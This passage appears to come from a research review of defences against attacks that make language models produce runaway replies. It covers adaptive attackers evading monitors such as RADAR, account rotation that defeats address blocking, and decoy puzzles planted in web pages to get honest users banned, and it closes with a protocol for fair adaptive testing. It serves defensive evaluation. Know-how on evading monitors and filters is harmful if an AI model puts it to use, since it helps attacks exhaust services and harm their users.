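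Results on images do not settle how well rewriting text would work as a defence. An attacker can adjust every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, but has to replace whole tokens in a message, which makes the search harder. A paraphrase also changes a message far more than JPEG compression changes a picture. For both images and text, though, a cleaner's success against an unmodified attack is weak evidence that it would stop an attack designed to get past it.

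### What researchers have tested on length

Gu and colleagues conclude that none of the defences in their survey had faced an adaptive latency attacker. Taken literally, this conflicts with their own account of the twelve image cleaners, because GateDrain increases the work a service performs. The conclusion fits the rest of the survey better. TrackShield, for example, faced attacks that nobody had re-optimised to get past it. For language models, the survey gives no example of a length defence that withstood an adaptive test.

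Two other recent papers come closer without filling the gap. Zhang and colleagues trained RADAR, their monitor of the model's attention, on two existing attacks, Recur and LoopLLM. They then tested it on those attacks and on two other sources of runaway replies, questions with a missing premise and repetitive text forced into the model's output. RADAR correctly classified 96% to 100% of the successful cases from the two sources it wasn't trained on, depending on the model.

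This is better evidence than a test on familiar attacks alone, because it shows that what RADAR learned applies beyond its training data. But neither source included attacks designed to keep the model's attention looking normal.

Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that a loop can look normal on at least one of RADAR's measurements. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the score for how similarly attention is spread over words shared by the prompt and reply averaged 0.75 in loops, close to the 0.81 for useful reflection. RADAR still detected the loops, and its other measurement, the division of attention between prompt and reply, was far from normal. An adaptive attacker would have to keep both measurements in the normal range and still get a long reply. That might be difficult, but testing whether it can be done would be more informative than adding another fixed attack.

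The Chatter Attack paper includes a small adaptive test, in which the attacker adapts by changing identity, not the wording of the message. Miao and colleagues tested three account-based defences in their simulated service, first against an attacker with a single account or address and then against one who rotated between several. The table gives the average number of requests running at once, which was 2.2 without an attack and 17.4 under attack with no defence.

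| Defence | Single account or address | Rotating |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap for each account | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| Blocking internet addresses | 7.4 | 19.3 |
| Slowing down accounts | 10.2 | 14.3 |

Blocking addresses removed about two-thirds of the extra load, but none once the attacker began rotating them. The attacker needed only 5 addresses and 20 accounts. Rotation made blocking the worst of the three defences, although it would have ranked best in a test with a single address.

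However, the individual numbers are questionable. The spending cap allowed each account about 100,000 output tokens. At the average reply length for this version of the attack, a single account should have run out after about 13 replies. The simulation contained roughly 100 attack requests, so it is unclear why the load stayed as high as 13.2.

Ending suspicious replies early seemed to make matters worse, raising the number of running requests to 26.0. Miao and colleagues say new attack requests took up the freed capacity, but requests arrived at the same average rate in every condition. Differences of a few requests may therefore mean little. The change from 7.4 to 19.3 is large enough to take more seriously, and it has an obvious cause.

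A defence's failure against a fixed attack is more informative than its success, because an attacker who knows the defence can always use that attack or try to improve on it. Miao and colleagues tested three defences against the strongest version of Chatter Attack without adapting the attack to them. The most effective was a prompt telling the model to keep its reasoning to brief drafts, which cut the average reply to 5,088 tokens. That is still 12 times the normal length, and an attacker who rewrote the attack with this prompt in mind might produce longer replies.

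Gu and colleagues cite an even clearer failure, in which ReasoningBomb evaded an input detector 99.8% of the time, an output detector 98.7%, and both together 98.4%. An operator can reject these detectors for this attack without running an adaptive test.

### What the attacker's knowledge can't change

An output cap is the main exception to the sceptics' argument, because it limits output length whatever request an adaptive attacker finds. An operator can publish the cap without weakening it. Establishing the limit does not require testing the cap against many attacks, although the software that enforces it still needs testing.

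An attacker who knows the cap can look for parts of the system it doesn't cover. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can stay within every local limit and still overload the system as a whole. In one test of TrackShield, the tracker compared the objects' appearance in a step before the limit applied. Under attack, that step took 10.85 of the total 10.94 seconds, so the tracker was still far too slow even though the limit held. A chat service has similar gaps if it caps reply length but not input length, repeated calls or memory use.

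A limit can also replace delay with data loss. Gu and colleagues describe AESOP, an attack on a chain of specialised models. The defenders tried processing inputs in batches, limiting the queue and raising the confidence needed to pass work on, but the attack forced them to choose between a collapse in throughput and losing 96.7% of the data. Either outcome may be enough for an attacker who wants to disrupt a service.

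An attacker can target the defence itself. Some image systems refuse to answer when they can't verify a result, and an attacker can trigger those refusals. Similarly, if a chat service bans accounts for overlong replies, someone could plant a decoy puzzle in a popular web page and get honest users banned for asking about the page.

Evading a limit on reply length weakens the attack, but evading a perplexity filter need not. Miao and colleagues' rule blocked an address after three consecutive replies of more than 5,000 tokens. An attacker who kept every reply below 5,000 tokens would never trigger it, but would give up most of the 16,384 tokens that the model could otherwise generate. Evading a perplexity filter only requires different wording, and the reply may be as long as before.

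If the rule counts only consecutive long replies, an attacker can reset the count by sending an ordinary request between them. A rule based on total tokens over the past hour doesn't have that weakness, although an attacker with many accounts could still divide the total among them.

### When a beaten defence is still worth having

Sceptics sometimes treat a defence as worthless once someone has beaten it. For length inflation, the cost of beating it matters as well. Suppose an attacker spends $S$ tokens finding a prompt, then uses it $k$ times at a cost of $a$ tokens each time. If every use makes the victim generate $\Delta$ extra tokens, the attacker's return is

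$$G = \frac{k\,\Delta}{S + k\,a}$$

The table assumes that $a$ is 50 and $\Delta$ is 3,700, and treats input and output tokens as equally expensive.

| Tokens spent on the search | Prompt works 10 times | Prompt works 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 73 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 25 |

A defence that makes the search use a hundred times as many tokens makes the attack not worthwhile if the prompt works only ten times, but if it works 10,000 times, the attacker still gets 25 times as many tokens as the search used. Making the search use more tokens therefore helps most when the operator can also make successful prompts stop working, for example by blocking a prompt after it has appeared many times or by changing the rewriter every week.

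Some searches already take a lot of computation. In Chatter Attack, Miao and colleagues ran 3,000 steps to find one prefix, with a budget of 64 samples. If that means 64 candidates per step, the search evaluated about 192,000 candidates. A defence that multiplied this by 20 would raise the number to nearly four million. But an attacker who uses an open model can run the whole search on private hardware, where the operator can't see or limit the queries.

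Keeping the weights private also makes attacks harder. Miao and colleagues tested prefixes made for small open models on commercial services. The average reply on school mathematics rose from 854 to 1,060 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 and from 363 to 798 for OpenAI's o3. Those are factors of 1.2 and 2.2, compared with 31.5 when the same attack used the target model's weights. An attacker can instead search for prefixes directly on the commercial service, but then has to pay for the queries and may attract attention.

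Secrecy about the defence is less dependable. It may delay an attacker, but an operator shouldn't count on it lasting. Rejected requests reveal something about a service's filter, and response times reveal something about how much work it is doing. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on classifiers that found harmful inputs using only the processing time. They recommend assuming that attackers can see timing unless the operator has shown otherwise.

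### A fair test of a length defence

A useful test would give the attackers a full description of the defence, including its thresholds and any prompts it uses, but not the random choices it will make for a particular request, since a real attacker couldn't know those either. One group of attackers should have the model's weights and another only the interface that customers use, so that readers can tell how much protection comes from the defence and how much from keeping the model private.

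The researchers should then confirm that the attacks work without the defence, because almost any defence will seem to stop an attack that barely works. Gu and colleagues describe an independent re-examination which found that attacks on object detectors often failed on other model versions, model sizes or datasets. Another team couldn't reproduce the original sponge-example results.

One method of searching isn't enough. Miao and colleagues' results on the same model and mathematics problems show how much the method matters.

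| Way of finding the prefix | Average reply in tokens |
|---|---|
| No attack | 424 |
| Random changes, first version | 475 |
| Random changes, second version | 1,532 |
| Model of past results guides the search | 5,216 |
| The same, plus local random changes | 7,847 |
| Gradients from the model's weights | 13,346 |

A team that used only the first random search would have concluded that the undefended model was almost immune. A fair test needs at least one gradient-based search, one gradient-free search, and some attacks written by people. It should also include plain requests for enormous amounts of text, because those may get past a detector without any search.

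For each method, researchers should state the query budget and report the longest average reply found at several points within it. Suppose the best attack draws average replies of 600 tokens after 100 queries, 900 after 2,000 and 3,800 after 50,000. Researchers who stopped at 2,000 queries would report that the defence worked, but an operator who had all three figures could estimate how long it might hold.

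The test should count the tokens used by both the attacker and the victim. The attacker's total includes failed attempts as well as the final requests, and the victim's includes any tokens the defence generates, such as paraphrases or a judge's verdicts. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting such counts alongside elapsed time, since time depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. For a shared service, the test should also include attackers with many accounts and measure the throughput of benign requests.

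The defence should be tested on legitimate requests with the same settings that the attackers faced. Otherwise a team could report how well the defence blocks attacks at a strict threshold and how little it disrupts legitimate requests at a loose one.

A team other than the defence's developers should carry out at least some of the attacks. The developers know the defence best, but they have little reason to keep looking for a weakness after their first few attempts fail. When the developers of an attack test a defence, they may make it look weaker than it is by setting it up badly or choosing a weak version. Letting each side approve its own configuration before the test would prevent some disputes over the results.

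An output cap limits the length of every reply whatever the attacker does, so a test of the cap should concentrate on what it doesn't limit: long inputs, many calls, several accounts and requests that fill the server's memory. The test should run all of these attacks at once and report how many legitimate requests the service still completes.
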